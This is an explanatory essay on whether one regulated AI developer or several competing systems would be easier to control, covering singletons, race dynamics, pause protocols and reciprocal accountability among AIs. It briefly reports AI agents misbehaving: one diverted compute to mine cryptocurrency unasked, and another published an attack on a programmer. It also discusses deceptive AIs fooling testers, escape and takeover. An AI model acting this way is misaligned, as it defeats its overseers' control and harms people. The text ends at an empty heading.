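# One Regulated AI System or Several Competing Ones: Which Is Easier to Control?

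## The choice between one AI system and several

A few competing companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People who study AI's dangers disagree about whether this competition makes the technology safer. Some would prefer to have one organisation build it under close public supervision. Their opponents answer that one dominant AI system, even a regulated one, would be fragile and harder to control than several competing systems.

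An AI system is a trained model and the tools and permissions it runs with. A million copies of one model count as one system. The developer is the company or public body that trains the system and decides how people may use it. The frontier is the most capable systems at a given time and their developers.

The debate has produced three positions. Advocates of a single regulated developer want only one organisation to build the most capable AI, under the supervision of a public authority. Advocates of competition want several or many independent developers, so that no system or owner can dominate the rest. A third group accepts several developers but wants common rules and a common pace, so that a company that stops to test its systems does not lose to its competitors. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, took roughly the third position in September 2026. According to *Why I'm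 not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), he called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier and to let in more outside observers. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities improve without stopping development.

People who think a single AI system would be fragile give different reasons. The science-fiction writer David Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, grants that top-down control is stable but says that it brings "sterility, brittleness and locked-in stupidity". Brin wants many types of AI that hold one another to account, as rivals do in markets, courts and science. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, sees concentrated power as the greatest risk, a view Naam connects to family stories of life under an Egyptian dictatorship. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control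 in AI development* (2026) summarises a mathematical argument by Hector Zenil and colleagues that any AI powerful enough to count as general will behave in ways nobody planned for, so nobody can guarantee that it will do what people want. They favour a population of differing systems in which none dominates.

Brin's argument is about catching errors, Naam's is about tyranny, and Zenil's is about what a proof can rule out, so evidence for one does little to support the other two. Being fragile is also different from being hard to control. A system is fragile if one flaw can bring down everything that relies on it, and hard to control if people cannot correct a flaw they have seen. A single system could be fragile and still be easy to correct.

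### What "one" and "several" count

The choice between one AI system and several involves at least three separate numbers: how many developers there are, how many distinct AI systems there are, and how many people command those systems. Much of the debate conflates them.

One developer can run several systems. Anthropic, for example, had at least two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in mid-2026. The idea that AI systems could police each other therefore doesn't strictly require rival companies. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* lists this idea among the ways to keep AI safe. People might use some AI systems to critique, supervise and even rewrite others, and the whole arrangement might be safe even if no single system in it was. One developer could try this now. Brin (2023) doubts that it would achieve much, arguing in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI* that rivalry among AI systems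 is impossible if a corporation or a politburo controls them all. That seems too strong, since a company can have one model check another's work. But the company cannot easily supply a checker whose owner gains by making faults public.

The reverse case, in which several organisations are in command of one system, is probably more common. A bank, a hospital and a law firm may each have an AI assistant under its own brand name but rent the same model from the same developer. The Gradient Institute (2026) describes how this can mislead people. When two independent reviewers agree, their agreement is evidence that they are right, but agents that run on the same model can share its blind spots, in which case their agreement is very little evidence. The institute calls the resulting breakdown "monoculture collapse". It is a form of correlated failure, in which several systems fail in the same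 way at the same time because they share a cause.

Command of AI systems can also be concentrated while the companies stay separate. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI at first limited its new model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time for capability assessments. The public got access on July 9. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyberattack capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). The two companies compete fiercely, but one authority had a say in who could use these models. The government intervened only on access. If it could also direct what the systems did, it would hold most of the power of a monopolist without owning the companies.

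So the number of systems alone settles little. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, uses a stricter test, under which AI systems compete only if they have different goals, each holds only part of the power in the world, and none can destroy or control the others. Counting the models on a list of releases is much easier than finding out whether they would pass this test.

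### The range of arrangements

Power is most concentrated in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, as would a machine far more intelligent than people if nothing else could thwart it. Bostrom adds that a singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, so the term doesn't specify how many AI systems there are. He finds a singleton attractive because it could solve coordination problems that independent powers cannot, but its chief risk is that "all the eggs are in one basket".

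A single regulated developer is far more limited. It may be the only organisation building the most capable AI, but it is subject to a government, courts can rule against it, and other countries remain. There may also be other developers elsewhere in the world. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging only the Western efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), which would leave out China's developers.

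Critics of concentration often argue against a singleton and assume that their argument also rules out a single developer. Naam, in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, offers a choice between a "Plural" world and a "Singleton" world, where the latter means one ultra-powerful AI built by trustworthy people who happened to get there first. Someone can support a licensed and inspected monopoly without wanting that. Still, the AI Safety Book, an online textbook, defines an AI singleton as an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans, and lists a monopoly over AI development among the factors that make one more likely, along with a fast takeoff (a rapid jump in capability) and incentives to capture power.

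A handful of rival developers comes next in the range, with or without rules that bind them all. Their rivalry is a race if being first or ahead is worth enough that they may trade safety for speed. Two firms that compete on price or reliability are not racing in this sense. Forethought is concerned that, with several projects, each has a reason to move fast to get ahead of its competitors.

Wide diffusion is at the far end of the range, and it happens mainly through open-weight models. Anyone can download and run the weights of such a model, which are the numbers, also called parameters, that it acquires in training. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes this from open source, which also requires the training data and code. Models such as Claude and GPT are neither, since customers can reach them only through the developer's own service. The developer can monitor that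 service for abuse and switch it off, but it can do neither once the weights are on other people's computers. Diffusion also adds less variety than one might expect. If ten thousand people download the same model, each of them controls a copy, but the copies are all the same system until some of them retrain it.

Late 2026 has a bit of everything except a monopoly. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in Europe. That list already leaves out Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models. At the very top the field is narrower. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, calls the frontier a "three-lab race" between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. (Benaich invests in AI companies, though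 the description is not an unusual one.)

Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open model's score on a common index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points.

| Open-weight leader | Score | Days behind the closed frontier |
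|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, and overall) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (United States) | 323 | 177 |

Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer. The lag also varies by skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the best open-weight model half a year or more behind in cyber capabilities. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Anyone who wanted a single developer now would have to close or absorb the other eight companies on the institute's list, three of them Chinese. They would then have only months before open-weight models, which anyone can already download and build on, reached today's frontier.

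Common rules exist, but they are limited. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed voluntary safety standards, as CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). In a hostile account, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the document assigns audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. If that is right, the agreement falls well short of what the third position requires.

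### Four dangers

"Safer" can mean at least four things in this debate, and the number of developers does not push them all the same way.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The usual worry is about a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned system is still under control if engineers notice the problem and can retrain it or shut it down.

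Misuse by outsiders is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm by people who have no part in running it, such as criminals who use it to break into computer networks. In a seizure of power by insiders, executives or officials use the AI they are in charge of to escape the checks on them. Accidents are harms that nobody intended and that people can still put right.

The sharpest trade-off is between two kinds of deliberate abuse. Wider access gives more people the chance to do harm, while tighter control leaves a small group able to impose its own values on everyone else. The AI Safety Book calls the first bottom-up misuse and the second top-down misuse. A rule that keeps a dangerous model away from the public lowers the first risk but raises the second, because only a few people then have the model. Naam accepts the risks of having several systems, and expects accidents, malicious use and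 unintended side effects.

Loss of control is less straightforward. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that five developers build five systems with independent faults. The chance that at least one of the five is misaligned is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The chance that all five are is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With a single system, both figures are 10%. If one misaligned system can do irreparable damage on its own, the relevant figure is 41%, and five systems are much worse than one. If sound systems can contain an unsound one, five look far better. But five systems that always fail together are no safer than one, so the case for competition depends heavily on how correlated their failures are.

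The arithmetic also assumes the one-in-ten chance is fixed, but a race could raise it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached agreed danger thresholds, and that some cited what competitors might do.

Forethought's list of considerations calls the overall effect of a single project on security unclear. It says a single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more resources to protect them, but might provoke larger and earlier attacks. Dividing power also would not end attempts to seize it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay sympathetic to a world of many AI powers, concedes that such a world would face a continuous risk of takeover attempts by one or another of them.

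A similar conflict can arise within a single model, where an experiment by Zenil and colleagues suggests that being hard to misuse may be at odds with being easy to correct. They gave AI systems different roles and tried to argue them into extreme positions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful views, but the same rigidity made them harder to correct if something was already wrong with them. Open models were easier to move in both directions. The experiment is weak evidence about how powerful systems would act, because it tested what models said when provoked and the models it used are now old.

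Which arrangement looks best therefore depends a good deal on which danger a person fears most. Naam prefers plural AI but, when asked what evidence would change that preference, named only coming to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of human extinction. Many people who want a single developer already believe this.

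## The case for a single regulated developer

The case for a single developer starts from the fear of losing control of an AI system. Its supporters think that making a very capable system safe will take an unknown amount of time, and that a company with close competitors can't take as long as the work requires.

Suppose engineers can add an essential safeguard only after the rest of a system works, and that building and testing it takes six months. A developer two years ahead can take the six months. If the nearest rival is only two months behind, the developer can still pause, but the rival will then finish first and may skip the safeguard. A safeguard that makes the system far slower to run creates a similar problem, because customers will go to a rival that leaves it out. A developer with no rivals loses little in either case. It might still hurry to please a minister or earn back its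 costs, but nobody would overtake it during testing. Researchers have tried to make this effect precise with mathematical models of races.

Bostrom's case for a singleton is a broader version of the same argument. His examples of coordination problems include arms races, which are expensive even without a war, and a scramble to colonise space that would burn up shared resources. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book on machine intelligence, lists the expected effects of collaborating on AI instead of racing. These include more safety, slower progress and more sharing of ideas about safety, which rivals have commercial reasons to keep to themselves.

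Bostrom claims only that a singleton could be good, not that it would be. A badly run country can fall behind its neighbours, lose its people to emigration, or copy what works elsewhere. A bad singleton would have none of these remedies, and good enough surveillance might make it permanent. A single regulated developer would leave some of these remedies in place, along with some of the rivalry. Bostrom's argument about arms races applies fully only if there are no rivals anywhere, and a national monopoly cannot rule out rivals abroad.

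Supporters add that one developer is easier to inspect and to guard. An inspectorate with ninety qualified people could place all of them in one organisation, where they would have only one set of tools and records to learn, or ten in each of nine. According to a RAND study cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), keeping model weights from well-resourced states may be impossible without government help, and a government can protect one site more thoroughly than nine.

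### The unilateralist's curse

The remaining argument is about the number of people who can make a fatal mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group in which each member can take a step that will affect everybody. All of them mean well, and each will act if they think the step would do more good than harm. The unilateralist's curse is that a harmful step will be taken if even one member misjudges it, which becomes more likely as the group grows. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but his decision was enough to introduce what became the country's most hated pest.

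In the mathematical version, each member's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error. Let *p* be the chance that a given member's error makes a harmful step look worthwhile. If the errors of *N* members are independent, the chance that at least one member goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the harm is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation), *p* is about 16%, and the chance that at least one of four members goes ahead is about 50%.

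The same formula applies to AI developers. Suppose each has a 1% chance of making a disastrous release. The chance of at least one disaster is 1% with one developer, 1 − 0.99⁵ or about 5% with five, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ or about 39% with fifty.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the developers' errors are independent. If all fifty rely on the same flawed safety test, the chance of at least one disaster falls below 39%. If their errors are perfectly correlated, it falls back to 1%, but any failure then involves all fifty. By contrast, if rivalry leads five developers to accept a 3% risk each instead of 1%, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 5% to 14%.

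A single developer with a 5% chance of causing a disaster is no safer than five developers with a 1% chance each, so a merger reduces the risk only if the merged company is not much more careless than the companies it replaces. If each release has an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in fifty releases is 39%, whether one developer makes them all or fifty developers make one each. A monopoly lowers the risk if it makes fewer dangerous decisions or better ones, but having only one developer doesn't guarantee either.

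Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity" rather than a monopoly. Under this principle, people who could each act alone become less willing to do so. They can pool their evidence and decide together, or, if they can't talk to one another, each can demand a better case before acting. In one of the paper's models, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations of the error for each of two decision-makers and to 1 for each of four. Five developers that made every dangerous release a joint decision could escape the unilateralist's curse without merging, so the argument supports common rules as much as it supports a single developer.

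The opposite problem arises when any member of a group can block a step. Good steps then happen too rarely, as sometimes occurs with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. An international AI project that gave every member state a veto would have this problem, though too few releases may be better than too many when nobody can reverse them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay written in reply, defends acting without general consent. That defence is plausible for inventions whose harms people can undo, but supporters of a single developer have in mind a release that nobody can reverse.

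### Why training costs favour few developers

A market may end up with very few developers whether or not anyone plans it. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, analyse the economics of foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses. Training one is expensive (GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more), but each answer it then gives costs little. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as the number of customers grows, and a newcomer needs a great many customers to match the leader's costs. One model can also serve many trades with small changes, and the chips, data and skilled staff that a newcomer needs are scarce. Economists call such an industry a natural monopoly because, on production costs alone, a single producer would be most efficient. Each additional producer would repeat much of the same training.

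The market did not move towards monopoly at first. The revised *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI's large lead of 2023 had gone. Sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running them. Korinek and Vipra still expect pressure towards monopoly, because spending on computing power for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year. The outcome depends on whether revenue keeps up with that spending.

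Suppose training a competitive model costs $1 billion a year and customers pay all developers together $10 billion a year above running costs. The market can then support at most ten developers. If training costs triple every year while that revenue doubles, it can support two after three years and one after five. If revenue also triples, the number stays at ten. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether training costs or revenue will grow faster. They also describe a feedback loop in which the developer with the best private model uses it to build the next one sooner and pulls further ahead. With three companies at the frontier in late 2026, the market appears to support only a few developers, but still more than one.

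If the market is heading towards one or a few firms anyway, governments have to decide whether to regulate them or break them up. Vipra and Korinek would regulate first. They want regulators to keep the market open to newcomers, for instance by policing mergers and exclusive deals for computing power, and to treat the leading developers somewhat like electricity companies. A developer might need a licence that depends on its safety, prices and quality of service. It might also have to spend on safety research in proportion to the risks it creates, much as banks must hold capital against losses. If other measures failed to keep the market open, Vipra and Korinek would break companies up as a last resort. They would divide them by function, as American authorities did with the telephone company AT&T, so a model developer might be separated from its chip business but would remain a single model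 developer.

Vipra and Korinek think a responsible monopolist would be preferable to "breakneck competition" on safety grounds, because society would have time to understand the technology and regulate it. The 2024 revision adds that if AI comes to pose serious dangers, governments may have to sacrifice some competition to prevent them. But this argument depends heavily on the monopolist being responsible, and their economic analysis gives stronger reasons to expect a dominant developer than to trust it. They also warn that a monopolist could use its profits to develop more powerful models faster, and that concentration makes regulatory capture more likely, where the regulator comes to serve the company it oversees.

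### National and international projects

The best-known American proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund the programme, private companies would take part, and the Pentagon would help give it priority. The plan has the concentration that supporters of a single developer want, but because the commission aimed to beat China, it also has the hurry they want to avoid. The commission did not call for closing private AI developers.

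Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government could go further by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. The government might compel companies to accept contracts, and it might control who gets advanced chips. Nobody outside the project could train a frontier model without those chips, so the government would have a monopoly without nationalising any company. Whether the law allows this is disputed.

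International versions would share control among countries. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" refer to the European particle-physics laboratory, where member states jointly pay for equipment that none would buy alone. These proposals vary, and some would put a public laboratory alongside the existing companies. The Multinational AGI Consortium, proposed in 2023, would instead be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits, though companies could still build narrower systems.

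Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers who should run a single AI project that might become powerful enough to govern the world in practice. A company's AI would answer to the company's chief executive or largest shareholders, so Forethought prefers a group of governments, in which the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. It favours a coalition of democracies with a temporary charter that members must renegotiate after some years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did. Countries would have fixed votes, weighted roughly by size. If votes instead changed with population, a country could seize control by creating millions of digital citizens. Giving every country one vote would mean that people in about a hundred small countries each had at least a hundred times an American's voting power. Forethought presents all this as tentative and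 does not argue that such a project would be best overall.

### How a single project might stop itself

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts to propose seven safety features for any US government project to develop AGI, but takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development.

The first concerns information. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training compute had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies set up in 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, it cut the delivery time for critical intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with their managers about safety could take the dispute to a panel through a representative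 who kept them anonymous.

The rules for pausing are the most detailed part. Any technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run by telling one designated colleague, much as Toyota's production workers can stop the line. The designated colleague would have no dealings with the model, so the model could not talk them out of stopping. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and the project's board would have the final word on resuming. The president could also order a halt.

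Even without an alarm, the project would stop at fixed points: before training, after the first stage of training, before staff used the model for their own work, and before the model gained access to new systems or data. At each point, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that continuing is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to make a watertight case for very advanced models before it becomes possible to build them, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

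The other five features support these two:

- Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to reject new training runs or wider permissions.
- Internal auditors would examine how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- A geopolitics division would follow foreign AI projects and prepare for theft of the weights, threats of attack or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
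- A verification project would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, possibly with controls built into chips.
- A plan for automated research would limit what AI systems could do without approval when they worked on building better AI.

A government could impose most of these requirements on five companies as well as on one. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, centralisation adds a single set of thresholds for pausing, which no domestic competitor can undercut. Hastings-Woodhouse also recognises that fear of foreign adversaries could tempt those running the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when its tests are inconclusive.

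### One body trains, many companies sell

Another design would limit the monopoly to the largest training runs. One closely monitored body would do all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. It would also test the result for catastrophic risks and adapt models for its own research, but could do nothing else. More than five companies would then adapt the trained model for particular uses, test it in those uses and sell the products. They would compete on price and quality, while the training body could not charge customers monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. Some countries' electricity markets work a little like this, with rival suppliers selling power over one grid.

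This design would remove the domestic race in pre-training and leave less commercial power in one place. Its weak point is the boundary between the training body's work and the companies' work. Much of the recent improvement in AI reasoning has come from later stages of training. If the companies control those stages, they could start racing there, but if the training body controls them too, it becomes more like an ordinary monopolist. Either way, the training body would have the strongest models before anyone else, and the design's supporters concede that they do not yet know how firmly rules could limit its power. The companies' products would also share one underlying model and any flaws it had.

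### Slowness and foreign rivals

One objection to a monopoly is that it would be slow. Some supporters agree, but they want slower progress at the frontier and think delaying the benefits of AI is justified if it gives time to make it safe. Existing models would remain useful in the meantime, and under the split design companies would still compete to find new uses for them. Other supporters argue that a single project need not be slow, since it could pool chips and researchers and avoid training much the same model several times.

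The two replies are compatible only if the project uses its pooled resources to get well ahead and then uses that lead to make time for testing. If it keeps advancing without pausing, it gives up the extra time it was meant to provide. The pause rules therefore matter a great deal, and the commission's racing programme is an uneasy model for people worried about control.

Foreign rivals are a harder problem. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, so an American monopoly that stopped for six months to add a safeguard could lose its lead halfway through. Supporters can answer that two national projects are still better than nine companies, because at a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2% instead of 9%. Two governments may also find it easier to reach an agreement than nine companies in several countries. But supporters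 who give this answer can no longer claim that there would be no reason to hurry, and must instead hope that the two remaining rivals will agree to slow down.

Forethought suggests that a coalition could improve the odds by including every country essential to making advanced chips, which would make it harder for outsiders to catch up or to threaten the project's supplies. But outsiders who expected the project to dominate them might steal its weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack it. Forethought therefore suggests that the coalition promise them a large share of the benefits and credibly assure them that it will respect their sovereignty. It would still be reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project, so China would have to trust promises from an organisation it did not help to run.

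## The case for several competing AI systems

Supporters of competition would rather not rely on promises from whoever controls the strongest AI. They expect any dominant system to have faults its developer missed or, eventually, an owner who abuses it, so they want other systems with the ability and motive to push back. The draft paper *The polarity problem* suggests that worlds with several powerful AIs tend to be safer for people than worlds with one. Several other writers agree, though for quite different reasons.

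### Why a single system might be fragile

People who call a single system fragile rarely spell the argument out. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. All copies of one AI system have the same flaws, including flaws that nobody has found yet.
2. If no other system is as capable, nobody can reliably detect those flaws or resist the system when it acts on them.
3. An error, or a bad command from whoever is in charge, therefore reaches everything that relies on the system at about the same time.
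4. Rival systems with different flaws and different owners would catch some errors, oppose some bad commands and limit how far the rest could spread.

Copies of the same trained model clearly share flaws, but the claim about detection is weaker. Checking work is often easier than doing it, so people and weaker AI systems can catch some of a stronger system's mistakes, just as a student can follow a proof they couldn't have found. Deliberate deception is harder to catch. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation would put less effort into red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points) than a whole industry would, and would be easier for a deceptive AI to fool. Members of the public have often found problems in released models that the developers' own testers missed. A single developer could get some of the same benefit by inviting outsiders to attack its models,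 but it would decide whom to invite.

How far an error spreads depends on how people use the system. A regulator could make the developer introduce each new version in one region first, or make hospitals keep their old software running as a backup. The same essay gives the example of the seL4 microkernel, a small program at the core of an operating system. Each component running on seL4 can access only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission to use, and a mathematical proof shows that this isolation holds. Autonomous systems that used seL4 withstood a challenge from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. So a system may be resilient even if each of its parts can fail. But all the parts rely on the same kernel, so seL4 supports the case for one very carefully designed core at least as well as the case for competing systems.

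The case therefore depends mostly on what rivals would add. Suppose that four rivals each have an independent 40% chance of detecting a dangerous flaw in a fifth system. The chance that all four miss it is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. Now suppose that half of all dangerous flaws come from training methods that every developer uses, and that none of the rivals can detect those. The chance of a miss rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.13, or about 56%, and adding a hundred more rivals would lower it only to 50%. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors real models share. The rivals must also be strong enough to act on what they find and disposed to do so.

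### Brin's reciprocal accountability

In the 2023 WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul*, David Brin argues that the only method that has ever restrained powerful people is to set other powerful people against them under rules that limit cheating. He calls this reciprocal accountability and wants to extend it to AI.

Brin's main reason is speed. He thinks AI systems will soon act too quickly for people to follow, and that only another AI will then be fast enough to catch one that lies or cheats. Laws take years and need political agreement, and any country or company that sees an advantage in opting out can do so. Rival AIs, by contrast, would get better at catching one another as they got better at everything else. In an interview with Techstrong TV (2026), Brin compared the situation to a lawsuit. Someone attacked by a clever lawyer hires their own lawyer, and someone attacked by a malicious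 AI would hire a "white hat" AI.

However, people can't hold an AI accountable unless they know which one did the harm. A model may run as thousands of copies, which can start more copies, and Brin complains that nobody can single out an individual to accuse in such "amorphous blobs". He points out that living things had membranes from very early on, so evolution could act on separate individuals. He wants every highly capable AI to have a registered name and a physical address, which he calls a Soul Kernel.

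The kernel would sit in one piece of computer memory, although most of the AI's work could happen elsewhere. A customer or a rival could query it to confirm that a registered AI was responsible for a particular action. Brin wants the kernel tied to hardware because a clever AI might forge an identity that consisted only of code. Even a blockchain, a shared ledger that is meant to be tamper-proof, might not be safe, because its security depends on theories that people understand, and an AI might understand better ones. Less capable AIs would need a registered AI to vouch for them.

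Enforcement would come mostly from people, companies and well-behaved AIs refusing to do business with any AI that couldn't prove its identity. An AI that lost its kernel, perhaps after a court case, would have to find another host that the public trusted or offer a version of itself that seemed safer. An AI that exposed another's bad behaviour and helped to stop it might earn more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources. Brin sees an advantage in not having to list every kind of bad behaviour beforehand.

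Brin (2026), in *AIlien Minds*, discusses a product that lets Google's Gemini run on a single disconnected server and disappear when the server is unplugged. He objects that isolation gives AIs a reason to escape, and that any that do will be the ancestors of all later ones. His book of the same name adds to his scheme "disputation arenas", formal contests modelled on courtrooms and scientific peer review. In *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds* (2026), Brin published a summary by the AI model Claude and called it accurate. According to the summary, a clear win, a compromise and even a stalemate would each produce something useful. Brin also says that any competitive system soon falls apart without rules, and that somebody has to make them. He imagines an "overmind" that lightly regulates the rivals and otherwise leaves them alone.

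The scheme has some serious gaps. One reader of Brin's blog pointed out that a person is tied to one body, whereas an AI need not run on any particular machine. A kernel can show who was responsible for an act, but destroying it wouldn't stop copies already running elsewhere. Brin also wants the rivals to have roughly equal strength, but rewarding the best informers with extra processing power would make them stronger than the rest. And somebody has to decide whether an accusation is true, but Brin openly declines to design the courts. If people can't follow what the AIs are doing, an AI could collect rewards for inventing offences by its competitors. If other AIs are the judges, they will need watching too.

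Brin says he doesn't know whether reciprocal accountability will work, only that nothing else can. The second claim is too strong, partly because one of his own examples counts against it. In *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, a book excerpt published in Metro Silicon Valley, he credits the 1975 Asilomar moratorium on genetic engineering with producing safety practices that lasted almost half a century. He says it worked because the important laboratories were known, open and still few, and he uses the case to explain why a pause in AI would fail now. But a licensing system or a single regulated developer is meant to ensure that AI developers are few and known.

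### Broad access and defensive technology

Ramez Naam argues that safety in a "plural world" comes from almost everyone having a powerful AI. This argument doesn't depend on a court for AIs. Presumably a fraudster's AI would face those of the victims, their banks and the police, and citizens would be much better equipped to resist a government that wanted to oppress them.

Naam also argues that anyone willing to accept concentrated power to avoid runaway AI should have extremely strong evidence, because more than a century of history shows the dangers of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. This is a reasonable demand, but the fear is no longer entirely hypothetical. Brin describes an agent with links to the Chinese company Alibaba that diverted computing power from its own training to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Another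 agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, though a badly worded instruction may have been to blame. Neither case comes close to the risk of human extinction that would change Naam's mind.

A reader who commented on Naam's essay asked whether anyone would want a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison is unfair to most uses of AI, but the safety of broad access does depend on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. A bank may be no worse off when both it and thieves get better AI, if the bank's AI can find and fix security holes before the thieves' AI finds them. But if one person's AI can design a virus that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine, a billion other people with AIs may not be able to help in time.

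In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues for "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He thinks people should speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and prefer those that work without a central authority deciding who the good people are. Examples include vaccines, air filtration and software with mathematical proofs of its security. One of his historical examples is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult and so helped a decentralised system of government survive.

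Buterin is less sure than Naam that a world of many AIs would stay that way. He draws on his experience with Ethereum, whose community tries to stop any one program from running too much of the network. The share of the most popular program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. He suspects a balance among AIs would be unstable in the same way. He thinks having several AI developers is not enough, and that a new competitor whose main product is a better means of attack could make everyone less safe.

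### Learning from more than one attempt

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), AI researcher Beren Millidge calls a future with one all-powerful AI "AI monotheism" and a future with many "AI polytheism". With only one AI, everything depends on that system's aims, and its developer has to get them right at the first attempt. If there are many, a misaligned AI is a setback that the developers of later systems can learn from.

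Millidge thinks this matters because people have solved almost no hard problems without feedback. He thinks alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to devise a method for aligning GPT-4 without seeing it or any of the models that led to it, and might not have known where to begin. A few years of trial and error with earlier models then produced methods that worked reasonably well. A polytheistic world would also put less pressure on developers to hurry, since one that came second would lose some customers rather than control of the future.

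The point about repeated attempts seems right, but it doesn't strictly require several developers. A monopolist could also build a series of systems and learn from each, as long as no failure was irrecoverable. Millidge's argument depends on no single AI being able to take over when something goes wrong. He thinks strong rivals help prevent a takeover, because an AI more powerful than any other could still be much weaker than all the others combined. Well-behaved AIs could band together against a rogue one, as a society contains its criminals. This works only if enough of them are well behaved and attack isn't much easier than defence.

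Millidge also thinks competition might produce values that people would recognise. Plankton face some of the most intense competition in nature, but evolution hasn't reduced them to one dominant species. Human affection and anger at cheats also evolved under competition, because groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't. AIs that dealt with one another repeatedly and remembered who had cheated might develop something similar. This would require, among other things, roughly equal power, gains from trade, and limits on how well each AI can calculate when cheating would benefit it.

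Millidge acknowledges that the conditions might fail. Very capable AIs might work out the best moment for each betrayal and have no use for general rules against it. They might also merge into a "super-mind", which could be another route to a singleton. Competition could also erode good values, since an AI that spends some of its effort on helping people may lose ground to one that spends all of it on expanding. Millidge says he has no good answers about what people should do in a world of many AIs. His best suggestions are to align as many of them as possible and to make sure their values overlap.

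### Rough equality among the people in charge

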